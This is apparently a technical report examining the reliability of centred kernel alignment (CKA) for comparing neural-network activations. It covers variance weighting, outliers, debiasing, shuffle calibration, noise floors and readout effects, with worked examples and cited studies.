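Suppose a set of principal directions holds a fraction $q$ of the total squared variance. Deleting those directions gives a CKA of $\sqrt{1-q}$ with the original activations, and replacing their values with unrelated ones of the same variance gives $1-q$. A CKA of 0.995 could therefore come from deleting directions that hold 1 percent of the squared variance, or from replacing the values in directions that hold half a percent.

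The directions that hold 1 percent of the squared variance can be a tiny fraction of all directions or nearly all of them. If 100 directions share the variance equally, a single direction holds 1 percent of the squared variance. If the standard deviations instead fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on over hundreds of directions, deleting all but the largest three still gives a CKA of 0.997 with the original activations, even though the deleted directions held about 17 percent of the ordinary variance.

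A feature's weight in CKA also depends on how many units carry it. *Contravariance Theory* lists duplicated and redundant features among the things that shift linear CKA. If 16 units carried copies of the second feature in the example, their total variance would equal that of the first unit. Scrambling all the copies would then lower CKA to 0.5, even though the information lost would be the same as before.

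### Two measures that weight small directions more

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, compared CKA with two older measures that give small directions more weight.

Orthogonal Procrustes distance is the squared remainder of a Procrustes fit that allows rotation and reflection but no rescaling. With both matrices centred and scaled to a Frobenius norm of 1, it is

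$$d_{\mathrm{Proc}}=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\|Y-XQ\|_F^2=2-2\,\|X^{\top}Y\|_*$$

where the nuclear norm, $\|\cdot\|_*$, is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The distance runs from 0 to 2. If the two runs share the same directions and differ only in how far the activations spread along each, it equals the sum of squared differences between their singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. As Ding and her co-authors point out, CKA in the same case depends on fourth-power terms, so the largest singular values dominate it.

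Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) is a variant of CCA. Call the correlation between the i-th pair of matched directions, one from each run, $\rho_i$. Ordinary CCA scores average these correlations equally. PWCCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original activations:

$$d_{\mathrm{PWCCA}}=1-\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle|$$

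Here $h_i$ holds the values of all inputs along the i-th direction, scaled to length 1, and $x_j$ holds the activations of unit j. Applied to the four inputs, the three measures give these distances:

| Distance from the original | Second unit doubled | Second unit scrambled | Weight of the second unit relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − CKA | 0.017 | 0.004 | 1/256 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.048 | 0.118 | 1/16 |
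| PWCCA | 0 | 0.2 | 1/4 |

Both alternatives put the scrambled copy further away than the stretched one. PWCCA ignores the stretch entirely, as CCA does.

### Deleting components from BERT

Ding and her co-authors ran their test on BERT, a transformer language model. They deleted a layer's principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them, one at a time, starting with the lowest-variance component. At each stage they trained a probe, a small linear classifier, to predict from the remaining components whether a film review was positive or negative. They also used each measure to compute the distance between the truncated activations and the full ones.

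A distance needs something to compare it with. They called a deletion detectable once its distance exceeded the average distance between BERT models trained from different random seeds. For the last layer, which has 768 units, the results were:

| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
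| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe scored 80 percent on the full activations, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When CKA crossed its threshold, only about 23 components remained and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

Ding and her co-authors then repeated the comparison with ten BERT models, 14 levels of deletion and five layers. They measured how well each distance ranked the versions by lost accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA, so CKA tracked the lost accuracy, but less closely than the other two.

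The 97 percent figure uses the typical difference between separately trained networks as its threshold. That difference is likely to be much larger than the difference between two runs of one network at different numerical precision, so CKA may have fallen below 0.995 much earlier. The experiment shows that CKA is slow to respond relative to differences between training seeds, but its percentages do not carry over to a fixed cut-off.

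Ebadulla, Gulati and Singh (2024), in *Normalized Space Alignment*, ran a similar test on the first and last layers of ResNet-18, an image network trained on CIFAR-10. On average, CKA crossed the seed threshold only after they had deleted 99 percent of the components. A measure that compares the shape of the two point clouds at several scales crossed it at 96 percent, and their own measure, which averages the differences in pairwise distances, crossed it at 90.25 percent. They had an interest in their own measure doing well, but CKA's late response matches the result for BERT. The thresholds alone do not show how much the deleted components mattered to the classifier.

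### Deleting the largest component first

Removing the largest components instead lowers CKA sharply. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, generated synthetic activations whose singular values fall off as 100, 50, 33.3, 25 and so on. Removing the largest component lowered CKA from 1 to 0.273, removing the largest two lowered it to 0.136, and removing the largest five lowered it to 0.043. The formula $\sqrt{1-q}$, where $q$ is the share of total squared variance removed, predicts 0.276, 0.135 and 0.043, so squared variance accounts for almost the whole effect.

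The largest component accounted for about 61 percent of the variance but 92 percent of the squared variance. Procrustes similarity also fell sharply, to 0.389. Correcting CKA for small samples made little difference, giving 0.262, so the low score is not an artefact of the estimator. Hundreds of components were unchanged, and a task that depended only on them would have been unaffected.

Raju also added noise only to the 478 smallest of 512 components. The other 34 held 90 percent of the variance. CKA stayed above 0.999 for the weakest noise and above 0.99 for moderate noise. It dropped below 0.95 at a noise level of 0.20, whereas the rank correlation between the two tables of pairwise distances dropped below 0.95 at 0.10. Very strong noise drove both scores towards zero because it made the variance of the small components large.

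This criticism applies only while the changed direction remains low in variance. Deleting or scrambling a low-variance direction cannot lower CKA by much, but amplifying it can, as multiplying the second unit by 8 did in the four-input example.

Real networks have spectra between the flat one and the steep one. When Raju kept only the 300 largest components of each representation, CKA between the reduced and full versions was 0.972 for image models and 0.993 for language models. Erasing a single concept from a language model's activations can also leave CKA at about 0.99.

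### Moving a few points

A few inputs can dominate the score in the same way as a few directions. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when some inputs all move the same distance in the same direction and the rest stay put. As the distance grows without limit, CKA between the original and the altered activations approaches

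$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{r}$$

where ρ is the share of inputs that stay put, $\bar{x}_S$ is their average activation vector before the move, $\overline{\|x\|^2}$ is the average squared length of all the centred activations, and r is the participation ratio.

This limit arises because the contrast between moved and unmoved inputs comes to dominate the new Gram matrix. CKA then measures only how prominent that contrast was in the original matrix. If the moved and unmoved inputs originally had the same average activations, the contrast was absent and CKA goes to zero.

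Moving a single input away from all the others has the same effect, because centring removes any shift that every input shares. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 20 and an input at a typical distance from the mean, CKA approaches a limit below 0.0005 as the input moves farther away. But under the same assumptions, the input must move about 47 times the typical distance from the mean, in a direction that the other activations do not use, to bring CKA down to even 0.71. Davari and colleagues also found that a single point needed a relatively long shift.

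A much smaller shift is enough to lower CKA when a whole class moves. One experiment used activations from the last hidden layer of an image network for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and moved one class in a direction that did not cross any class boundary. CKA quickly fell to almost 0, while a single linear classifier still classified both the original and the altered activations with more than 90 percent accuracy. In an artificial dataset of two well-separated clusters, moving one cluster away from the other lowered CKA below 0.2, although no point had moved relative to its own cluster. CKA with a Gaussian kernel gave similar results unless the bandwidth was small. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports the same decline when a perturbation keeps the classes linearly separable, and proposes a measure that remains stable in that case.

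In another experiment, Davari and colleagues trained a network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its own layers. The original network classified 85.9 percent of test images correctly. It scored 85.5 percent after training to make all its layers as similar as possible, and 85.4 percent after training to make them as dissimilar as possible. They also made the grid of CKA values between layers resemble a Christmas tree or a sword, and accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. In one network that had reached high similarity, the activations for a group of images from a single class had shifted far away from all the others, although the training did not specify this method.

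These experiments mainly show that CKA can be low without a functional change. The optimised networks also show that networks can be trained to produce a high score, but rounding errors and system prompts are not optimised to do this. Davari and colleagues say that some of these transformations may not occur in many applications, and that they did not intend to cast doubt on CKA in general.

### Large activations that both runs share

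An outlier that does not move is the bigger concern when a score is near 1. If one input's activations lie far from the others and stay the same in both runs, they add the same large entries to both Gram matrices and pull CKA towards 1. A few units with very large activations have the same effect if their values vary between inputs but not between runs.

Suppose the shared part is uncorrelated with the rest. Let a be the Frobenius norm of its Gram matrix, k the norm of the Gram matrix of everything else, taken to be equal in both runs, and s the CKA of everything else on its own. Then

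$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{a^2+s\,k^2}{a^2+k^2}$$

In the scrambled example, a = 64, k = 4 and s = 0. When s is 0, a must be about 14 times k for the score to reach 0.995. With 1,000 inputs, if the ordinary ones have a participation ratio of 20, a single input about 56 times as far from the mean as a typical one would be enough to produce that score, even if the other 999 had unrelated activations in the two runs.

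Long runs of layers with high CKA to one another often arise naturally in large image networks. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced these blocks to a small number of images that shared a feature, such as background colour, and produced very large activations. The blocks disappeared when those images were left out of the analysis, which showed that a few inputs could control CKA.

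Transformers produce activations large enough to have this effect. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Timkey and van Schijndel found values of up to 3,000 in a few units near the end of GPT-2, and that these units dominated several standard measures of similarity. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) report that the extreme values occur at a few tokens, whose activations then stay nearly constant from layer to layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the extreme values first appear at one layer, where the first token's activations grow abruptly and become highly consistent across inputs.

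Whether such a token affects CKA depends on what each row represents. If each row is the first token of a different text, centring removes most of the large vector because it is nearly the same for every text. If every token has its own row, the first token is an outlier in both runs and can keep the CKA score high. Khatri's rows come from the last token of the prompt, which excludes the first token. In Usama and Chang's per-token comparison, the sequence's first token matters only if it belongs to the user's query.

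Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence in *LastOPD* that large activations inflate CKA in language models. They compared Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the larger Qwen3-4B before training the smaller model to imitate the larger one. CKA between middle layers reached 0.99, although the models scored 24.5 and 82.9 percent on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. CKA was high for almost every pair of middle layers, averaging 0.98. Yang and colleagues found that a few units with massive activations dominated the CKA score. After they removed those units, the best-matching layers were closer in relative depth, and CKA between the models' last layers was only 0.38.

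This comparison was between two models, not two runs of one model. The gap in mathematics scores isn't by itself evidence against CKA, since similar middle layers can feed very different later ones. Removing the units provided stronger evidence, because it revealed differences between layers that the units had been hiding. A perturbation study on transformers could have the same problem, but this comparison doesn't show that Khatri's scores depended on such units.

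### When weighting by size is justified

Someone can accept this arithmetic and still think CKA is right to give high-variance directions more weight. Any summary of how inputs are arranged has to give more weight to large differences than to small ones. Low-variance directions often hold noise, and a measure that weighted all directions equally would mostly measure that noise.

Several of the critics' own results support this. PWCCA, which did best at detecting deleted components, did badly when Ding and her co-authors compared BERT models trained from different seeds. It rated the seventh layers of two such models as less similar to each other than the seventh layer was to any other layer in the same model. CKA could distinguish the matching layer in another model from layers three steps away. It also ranked layers by probe accuracy slightly better than Procrustes and clearly better than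 PWCCA. On the film-review task, the rank correlations were 0.905 for CKA, 0.890 for Procrustes and 0.829 for PWCCA. Ding and her co-authors suggest that random starting weights add noise mainly to the minor components, which CCA may overemphasize.

Ebadulla and colleagues likewise say that a good index should not change when low-variance components disappear. *POUR* (2025), a paper on making networks forget selected training data, proves that stretching the units slightly unequally changes CKA only slightly. It argues that CKA therefore stays reliable despite the randomness of training, and treats this stability as a reason to use it.

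Harvey and Lipshutz's readout result is a more precise defence of CKA, because it means that CKA weights directions roughly the way heavily penalised readouts do on average. This defence applies only to the average, since a particular probe may have been trained to read one low-variance direction. Such a direction can also matter a great deal to the network itself, because later layers can multiply it by large weights.

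The BERT experiment gives a rough idea of how much information small directions can hold. The probe's accuracy was initially 30 percentage points above chance. Deleting the smallest 55 percent of components lowered it by 5 points, and deleting the next 30 percent lowered it by another 5. With only the largest 3 percent left, accuracy was still 13 points above chance. A large component therefore contributed far more than a small one, which is a premise of the defence. But the smallest 85 percent together accounted for a third of the probe's advantage over chance, which is too much to dismiss as noise.

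Some of what looks like noise between seeds affects how models behave, and CKA tracked it less well than PWCCA or Procrustes in another test by Ding and her co-authors. The test used 100 BERT models that differed only in the seed for their final stage of training. They performed alike on ordinary examples, but their accuracy on a set of deliberately misleading sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. Distances between the models' activations predicted these differences with a rank correlation of 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA.

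Size is also an unreliable sign of informativeness among the largest activations, which can be essential to a network yet carry little information about how one input differs from another. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) notes that removing them makes a model collapse. When Yang and colleagues left the massive units out of their training objective, the smaller model's final score fell from 11.3 to 5.6 percent. But these activations seem to act largely as constants. Sun and colleagues describe them as implicit parameters of the model, and *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites evidence that the outlying units in the last layer add a constant push towards frequent words.

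Weighting by squared variance is therefore reasonable when the claim is about the overall arrangement, many directions and many inputs share the variance, and the readout of interest uses the directions with larger variance. If the variance is spread equally over 20 directions, deleting one lowers CKA to 0.975, so a score of 0.995 rules out such a deletion. If one direction or a handful of inputs holds most of the squared variance, almost any change to the rest is compatible with the same score. The participation ratio helps distinguish these cases, and recomputing CKA without the few largest units and rows shows whether those alone kept the score high.

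## The case that a CKA value needs a noise floor and a chance baseline

Another weakness of CKA, which also depends on the participation ratio, is that unrelated sets of activations score above zero. With few inputs and many units, they can score close to 1. Interpreting a value such as 0.995 therefore requires a chance baseline, the score that unrelated activations of the same size would get. A perturbation study also needs a noise floor, the score between repeated runs with nothing of interest changed. Most proposed corrections address only the chance baseline.

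### Why unrelated activations can score 0.995

If two activation matrices, each with n inputs and p units, contain independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero and variance one, each diagonal entry of their Gram matrices is the squared length of a row, which is about p. Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two independent rows, which has mean zero and variance p.

In the numerator of CKA, the off-diagonal products average out to zero, because the signs in one matrix are unrelated to those in the other. The n diagonal products do not average out. Each is about p², so the numerator is about np². The squared norm of either Gram matrix is about np² from the diagonal plus n²p from the roughly n² other entries. Therefore

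$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{np^2}{np^2+n^2p}=\frac{p}{p+n}$$

This derivation is the report's own, but the result is not new. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) give a version for matrices of unequal width in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* and credit it to Smilde and colleagues (2008). At equal widths, their version is p/(p + n + 1).

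With 4,096 units, unrelated activations have a CKA of about 0.58 on 3,000 inputs and about 0.995 on 20 inputs. The match with Khatri's minimum is a coincidence of the sizes chosen here, but it shows that a CKA value means little without the numbers of units and inputs.

The high score is correct in one sense, because twenty random points in 4,096 dimensions all lie at nearly the same distance from one another, so any two such sets have nearly the same shape. The score is high because neither set holds any information about which inputs are alike.

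Real activations have a lower baseline because their variance sits in few directions. If the variances along the principal directions are unequal, the same calculation goes through with the participation ratio r in place of p:

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{r}{r+n}$$

| Inputs | Unrelated activations, variance spread over 4,096 directions | Unrelated activations, participation ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|
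| 20 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.976 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 3,000 | 0.58 | 0.007 |

A researcher can also get the baseline from the data. Shuffling the rows of one matrix destroys the pairing between the two runs but keeps everything else. Averaged over all possible shuffles, CKA is exactly

$$\frac{\sqrt{\hat r_X\,\hat r_Y}}{n-1}$$

where $\hat r_X$ and $\hat r_Y$ are the participation ratios measured on those same n inputs. This follows because a shuffle pairs every diagonal entry of one centred Gram matrix equally often with every diagonal entry of the other, and likewise off the diagonal. In the four-input example the participation ratio is 1.12, so comparing the activations with shuffled copies of themselves gives 0.375 on average.

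### Debiased CKA

Debiased CKA starts by setting every diagonal entry of both Gram matrices to zero, because these entries cause the inflation. Each one compares an input with itself, so it is positive in both runs even if the runs have nothing in common.

Ordinary centring would now put nonzero values back on the diagonal. The second step therefore uses a modified centring, due to Székely and Rizzo (2014), that works only on the remaining entries. If $a_{ij}$ are the entries after the first step, then for i ≠ j

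$$\tilde a_{ij}=a_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}a_{il}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k}a_{kj}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l}a_{kl}$$

and the diagonal stays at zero. Each row of the new matrix sums to zero. The last step takes the cosine between the two new matrices, as before.

In the four-input example, debiasing changes the first row of the Gram matrix from (17, 15, −15, −17) to (0, 20.7, −9.3, −11.3). Doubling the second unit still gives a score of 0.983. The ordinary and debiased scores differ when the rows do not match. Swapping the second and third rows of a copy gave an ordinary CKA of 0.125, but the debiased score is −0.40. The inner product of two Gram matrices cannot be negative, but a matrix with its diagonal removed is no longer a Gram matrix, so the debiased score can fall below zero. A negative score means that pairs of inputs that are alike in one run tend to be unlike in the other, compared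 with a random pairing. The debiased score averages exactly zero over all 24 orderings of the rows.

Debiasing does not stop large directions from dominating CKA. Replacing the second unit's values with unrelated ones gave an ordinary CKA of 0.996 and a debiased CKA of 0.994.

The bias is severe in comparisons of networks with brains because these comparisons use few inputs and many measurements. Murphy and colleagues first compared random matrices, keeping one at 1,024 inputs by 1,024 units and widening the other from 10 to 250,000 units. Ordinary CKA rose as the second matrix widened (the formula predicts an increase from about 0.07 to 0.71), while debiased CKA stayed near zero.

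They then compared two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same photographs. One set of recordings came from functional MRI, with 720 images, and the other from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity. Ordinary CKA hardly changed when they shuffled the recordings so that each image was paired with the response to a different image. Debiased CKA was close to zero for the shuffled recordings and slightly positive for the correctly paired MRI data, but it showed no alignment for MEG. Only the debiased scores showed the known pattern in which early visual areas resemble early network layers.

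Random numbers scored higher on ordinary CKA than shuffled recordings did, even when each column of random numbers had the same mean and standard deviation as a column of the recordings. Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA responds to some general structure in brain data. A simpler explanation is that matching each column separately leaves out the correlations between columns, so the variance spreads over more directions, which raises the participation ratio and, with it, the baseline.

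### No estimator of CKA is free of bias

Debiased CKA can still be biased. The correction makes each of the three HSIC terms right on average, but CKA is a ratio of these terms, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased.

*Centered Kernel Distance* proves that no better formula could remove the bias in every case. The proof treats units as random draws from a larger population, as in a brain recording. In its example, every unit of one system responds to the inputs with pattern A, while each unit of the other has pattern A with probability q and an unrelated pattern B otherwise. The true CKA is

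$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{2q^2-2q+1}}$$

which is not a polynomial in q. The average value of any estimator based on a fixed number of units is a polynomial in q, because the number of A units follows a binomial distribution. The two therefore cannot agree over any range of q.

The squared distance that the paper proposes instead has an unbiased estimator, because it adds and subtracts HSIC terms without dividing:

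$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=h_{KK}+h_{LL}-2h_{KL}$$

The estimator skips every product in which an input meets itself or a unit meets itself. With n inputs and $p_X$ and $p_Y$ sampled units, its variance is at most a constant times

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\epsilon+\epsilon^2,\qquad \epsilon=\frac1n+\frac1{p_X}+\frac1{p_Y}$$

The largest of the three fractions accounts for most of the error, so adding inputs stops helping once the number of units is the limiting factor. The error also falls faster when the two representations are nearly the same, because the first term then vanishes.

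This result applies only in part to perturbation studies. A researcher who records a whole layer has not sampled its units, and the same units appear in both runs. The distance also depends on scale, so multiplying all activations by 1.5 would register as a change. The paper also warns that the usual way of estimating the error, resampling the data, becomes unreliable for distances at or near zero, which most small perturbations would produce.

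Sampling few units lowers the measured CKA, the opposite of the effect of sampling few inputs. An approximation in the same paper gives a CKA of about 0.83 for two separate samples of 100 units from one population with 20 effective dimensions, although the true value is 1.

### Calibrating by shuffling

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn the shuffled comparison into a correction that works for any similarity score. They shuffle the rows of one matrix at least 200 times, recompute the score each time, and take as a threshold τ the value that only about 5 percent of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

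$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

so anything at or below the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. For CKA the result closely matches the debiased version. If a study searches many pairs of layers and reports the best match, they apply each shuffle to all layers at once and take the best match again, because the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one.

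"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) claims that as networks grow, they come to represent the world in the same way, even when some learn from images and others from text. A re-examination of this claim using calibrated scores covered 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour agreement, the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common, stayed near 0.85.

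Neighbour agreement has a much lower baseline. By chance, two models share a fraction k/(n−1) of their k nearest neighbours, or about 1 percent here, regardless of the models' width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, because CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel showed no alignment after calibration. The trend in global similarity largely disappears, though a correlation of 0.45 remains.

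Calibration barely changes a score near 1 unless the threshold τ is also high. It divides the score's distance from 1 by 1 − τ, so a raw CKA of 0.995 becomes 0.988 with a threshold of 0.58 and stays at 0.995 with a threshold of 0.02. The shuffles are valid only if the rows are interchangeable. If each row is a token and many tokens come from the same text, the shuffles have to preserve that grouping.

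### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Shuffling cannot show whether two representations are similar only because both reflect the same data. Two photographs with nearly identical pixels will produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network, including one with random weights.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) show why a CKA value needs a chance baseline. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. At the first layer, the CKA between these random networks was 0.99, while the CKA between a trained network and a version fine-tuned on new images was only 0.95.

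Their correction computes a Gram matrix $K_0$ from the raw inputs and subtracts the best-fitting multiple of it from each layer's Gram matrix:

$$K'=K-\hat\alpha K_0$$

Here $\hat\alpha$ is the regression coefficient that leaves the smallest remainder. The remainder can have negative eigenvalues, which are removed before CKA is computed. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the related pair 0.72.

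That demonstration used only 20 images, so the chance inflation described above may account for part of the 0.99. A larger test on the CIFAR-10 test set measured how often the similarity between a pair of trained networks stood out from the similarities between random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, every trained pair stood out under the corrected score, but either none or 28 percent did under ordinary CKA, depending on how the random networks were made. From the fifth block onwards, no more than 4 percent stood out under either score.

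In a perturbation study, both runs usually see the same data, so they inherit similarity from the inputs that raises their CKA. Like the shared outliers in the previous section, this inherited similarity can hide changes in what the network computes beyond it. But it is still part of the representation, so a high CKA is correct to the extent that the perturbation leaves it intact. The corrected score measures only the similarity that remains after the inherited part is removed. Using it for language models also requires choosing how to measure input similarity, because prompts have no obvious counterpart to pixel values.

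### Does the bias cancel within one network?

A researcher who compares perturbations of one layer on one set of inputs can object that n and p never change, so the inflation is the same everywhere and drops out of the comparison. For some perturbations the objection is right. Let c be the CKA that unlimited inputs would give. If the activations are roughly Gaussian and the perturbation leaves the participation ratio at r, extending the calculation above gives

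$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx b+(1-b)\,c,\qquad b=\frac{r}{r+n}$$

Every loss, 1 − c, shrinks by the same factor, 1 − b, so the order of the perturbations and the ratios between their losses don't change.

The bias inflates absolute CKA values, which matters for any fixed cut-off. With r = 20 and 30 rows, b is 0.4, and a true value of 0.917 appears as 0.95, the cut-off that Usama and Chang use. The same bias could inflate their per-query scores when a query has few tokens, and averaging over queries reduces random error but not the inflation. Differences in width can also distort comparisons across models. Gröger and colleagues prove that at a fixed number of inputs, widening a representation with evenly spread variance pushes CKA towards 1 whatever the true similarity.

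The cancellation fails even within one layer when a perturbation changes the participation ratio. Suppose 20 of 4,096 directions share the variance equally. One perturbation replaces the values along one of the 20 directions with unrelated values of the same variance. Another adds independent noise, as large as the centred activations, evenly across all units. The same approximation gives these values of ordinary CKA:

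| Inputs | One direction replaced | Noise over all units |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.947 |
| 100 | 0.958 | 0.949 |
| 3,000 | 0.950 | 0.990 |
| Unlimited | 0.950 | 0.993 |

The noise looks like the larger change with 100 inputs or fewer, but much the smaller one with 3,000. The noise lengthens every row, which enlarges the diagonal of the second Gram matrix. The diagonal makes up one in 20 entries with 20 inputs, but one in 3,000 with 3,000 inputs. Using few inputs therefore lowers the score for the noise and raises the score for the other change. Debiased CKA ignores the diagonal and estimates the values in the last row of the table, although its estimates would vary widely with 20 inputs. The objection justifies using ordinary CKA to rank perturbations that don't change the spread of variance, which a researcher can check by comparing the participation ratios before and after the perturbation.

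### What repeated runs add

Within one network, a CKA value usually exceeds the chance baseline easily. With 3,000 inputs and 20 directions of equal variance, a perturbation that replaced the values along 19 of them would leave a CKA of about 0.06. This is about eight times the baseline of 0.007, so a shuffling test would correctly show that the two runs are related, even though most of the representation has been destroyed.

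A noise floor helps show whether a perturbation changes activations more than they vary anyway, which is usually the question in a perturbation study. To measure it, a researcher runs the unperturbed network several times under nominally identical conditions and computes CKA between the runs, using the same inputs, layer and estimator as in the main comparison. If the CKA between those runs is 0.9990, a perturbed run at 0.995 is five times as far below 1 as the unperturbed runs are. If the CKA between them is only 0.994, the same 0.995 is no evidence of an effect. Debiasing and shuffling cannot distinguish these cases, because both start from the assumption that the runs are unrelated.

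Since 1 − CKA grows with the square of a small change, the drops in CKA from independent sources roughly add. In the first case, the perturbation would account for about 0.004 of the 0.005. A single repeat is not enough to judge a small difference, because the spread among repeated runs matters as well as their average.

*Centered Kernel Distance* treats a related problem in brain recordings, where the response to one image varies from trial to trial. Its estimator is unbiased with one trial per image if the noise is independent across neurons. Correlated noise can bias the estimate in either direction, and adding images or neurons does not help. Using two trials per image removes the bias if each product of two neurons' responses takes one response from the first trial and the other from the second. Numerical noise in a network is probably correlated across units, since a rounding error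 in an early layer spreads to many units in later ones.

If repeated runs are bit-identical, as float32 runs can be, the noise floor is a CKA of exactly 1, and any measurable change falls below it. The comparison then shows that the perturbation changed the activations, which may have been obvious, but gives no scale for judging the size of the change. A researcher can instead set the floor using a variation that everyone accepts as harmless, but the conclusion then depends on which variation they choose. A floor as loose as the difference between training seeds, which Ding and her co-authors used, would count large changes as noise.

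## The case for judging activations by what the network does with them

A noise floor can show that a perturbation changed the activations more than repeated runs do, but not whether the change matters to the network. On the functional view, that depends on the readout, which is the probe, classifier head or later layers that turn activations into a decision. Within one network, the readout's weights stay the same when the activations change. CKA doesn't use those weights, and by design it ignores some changes to the activations that can alter every decision the readout makes.

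### Reversed signs and constant shifts

Suppose a readout outputs yes when the second unit is positive. For the same four inputs, with activations (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1), it outputs yes for the first and third. Reversing the sign of the second unit makes it output yes for the second and fourth instead, so all four outputs are wrong, but CKA between the original and changed activations is still exactly 1. A new readout fitted to the changed activations would learn a negative weight and get all four right, but the network does not refit its later layers between runs.

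Adding the same vector to every row also leaves CKA at 1. Suppose a readout outputs yes when the second unit exceeds 2, so it outputs no for all four inputs. Adding 4 to the second unit gives values of 5, 3, 5 and 3, and the readout now outputs yes for all four.

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations at one layer to change its behaviour, for example to make it refuse fewer requests. If every row receives the same vector, CKA at that layer is 1 however much the model's output changes.

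A linear layer only turns one constant shift into another, so CKA after it is still 1. After a nonlinear layer, the shift can affect some inputs more than others, which can lower CKA. If the next layer replaces negative values with zero, as many networks do, adding 4 to the second unit lowers CKA after that layer to 0.983. Subtracting 4 lowers it only to 0.998, although the second unit is then zero for every input and no later layer can recover what it encoded. The size of the drop is therefore a poor guide to what the network has lost.

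Subtracting one activation matrix from the other would reveal both changes. Reversing the sign changes the activations by 49 percent of their original norm, and adding the constant changes them by 97 percent. If the difference, measured before centring, is small compared with the centred norm of the original activations, it cannot be a reversal or shift of this size. Rounding errors are unlikely to produce either one. But even a small change can flip verdicts.

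### When a fixed readout flips

A linear readout computes a score, w·x + b, and answers yes if the score is positive. If a perturbation adds δ to the input's activations, the score changes by w·δ. The size of the original score, |w·x + b|, is the input's margin. The verdict flips when w·δ has the opposite sign to the original score and

$$|w\cdot\delta|>|w\cdot x+b|$$

Only the part of the change along w can flip an input's classification, so even a large change at right angles to w has no effect on it. The input's distance from the decision boundary is its margin divided by the length of w, and no change shorter than that distance can flip the classification. A small change along w can therefore flip only inputs that are close to the boundary. The condition uses the whole change in an input's activations, including any part shared by all inputs, which centring would remove.

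With more than two possible answers, the same condition applies to each alternative to the leading answer. A perturbation changes the output when its dot product with the alternative's weight vector minus the leading answer's exceeds the leading answer's lead over that alternative. A language model that always chooses the highest-scoring next token follows this rule at its final linear layer. At earlier layers the rest of the network is nonlinear, but for small changes the gradient of the score difference with respect to the activations takes the place of w.

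### Why average geometry says little about small margins

The formula for CKA doesn't include w or b, so the score gives no special weight to inputs near the boundary. Suppose 1,000 inputs have normally distributed activations, with the variance split equally among 20 directions, and a readout divides them at the mean of one direction. About 80 inputs lie within 0.1 standard deviations of the boundary. Moving each of those 80 by 0.2 standard deviations across the boundary changes the readout's output for 8 percent of all inputs. The change is about 1.3 percent of the norm of the activations, so the bounds derived earlier guarantee a CKA of at least 0.998.

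This perturbation targets the vulnerable inputs, and random noise would do less damage. If the activations and the noise are both normally distributed and the boundary passes through the mean, the expected share of flipped verdicts is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{s}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the activations along w and s is that of the noise. In the earlier example of noise spread evenly over 4,096 units and half as large as the centred activations, CKA was 0.998. For a readout along one of the 20 main directions, s is about 3.5 percent of σ, and 1.1 percent of verdicts flip. Nearly all of those flips occur within 0.1 standard deviations of the boundary.

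A readout can instead use a minor direction, along which the activations' standard deviation is 1 percent of the typical length of a centred activation vector. The same noise then flips 21 percent of the readout's decisions, while CKA stays at about 0.998. The number of flips depends on the readout's direction and on how many inputs have small margins, and CKA measures neither.

### Testing activations by plugging them in

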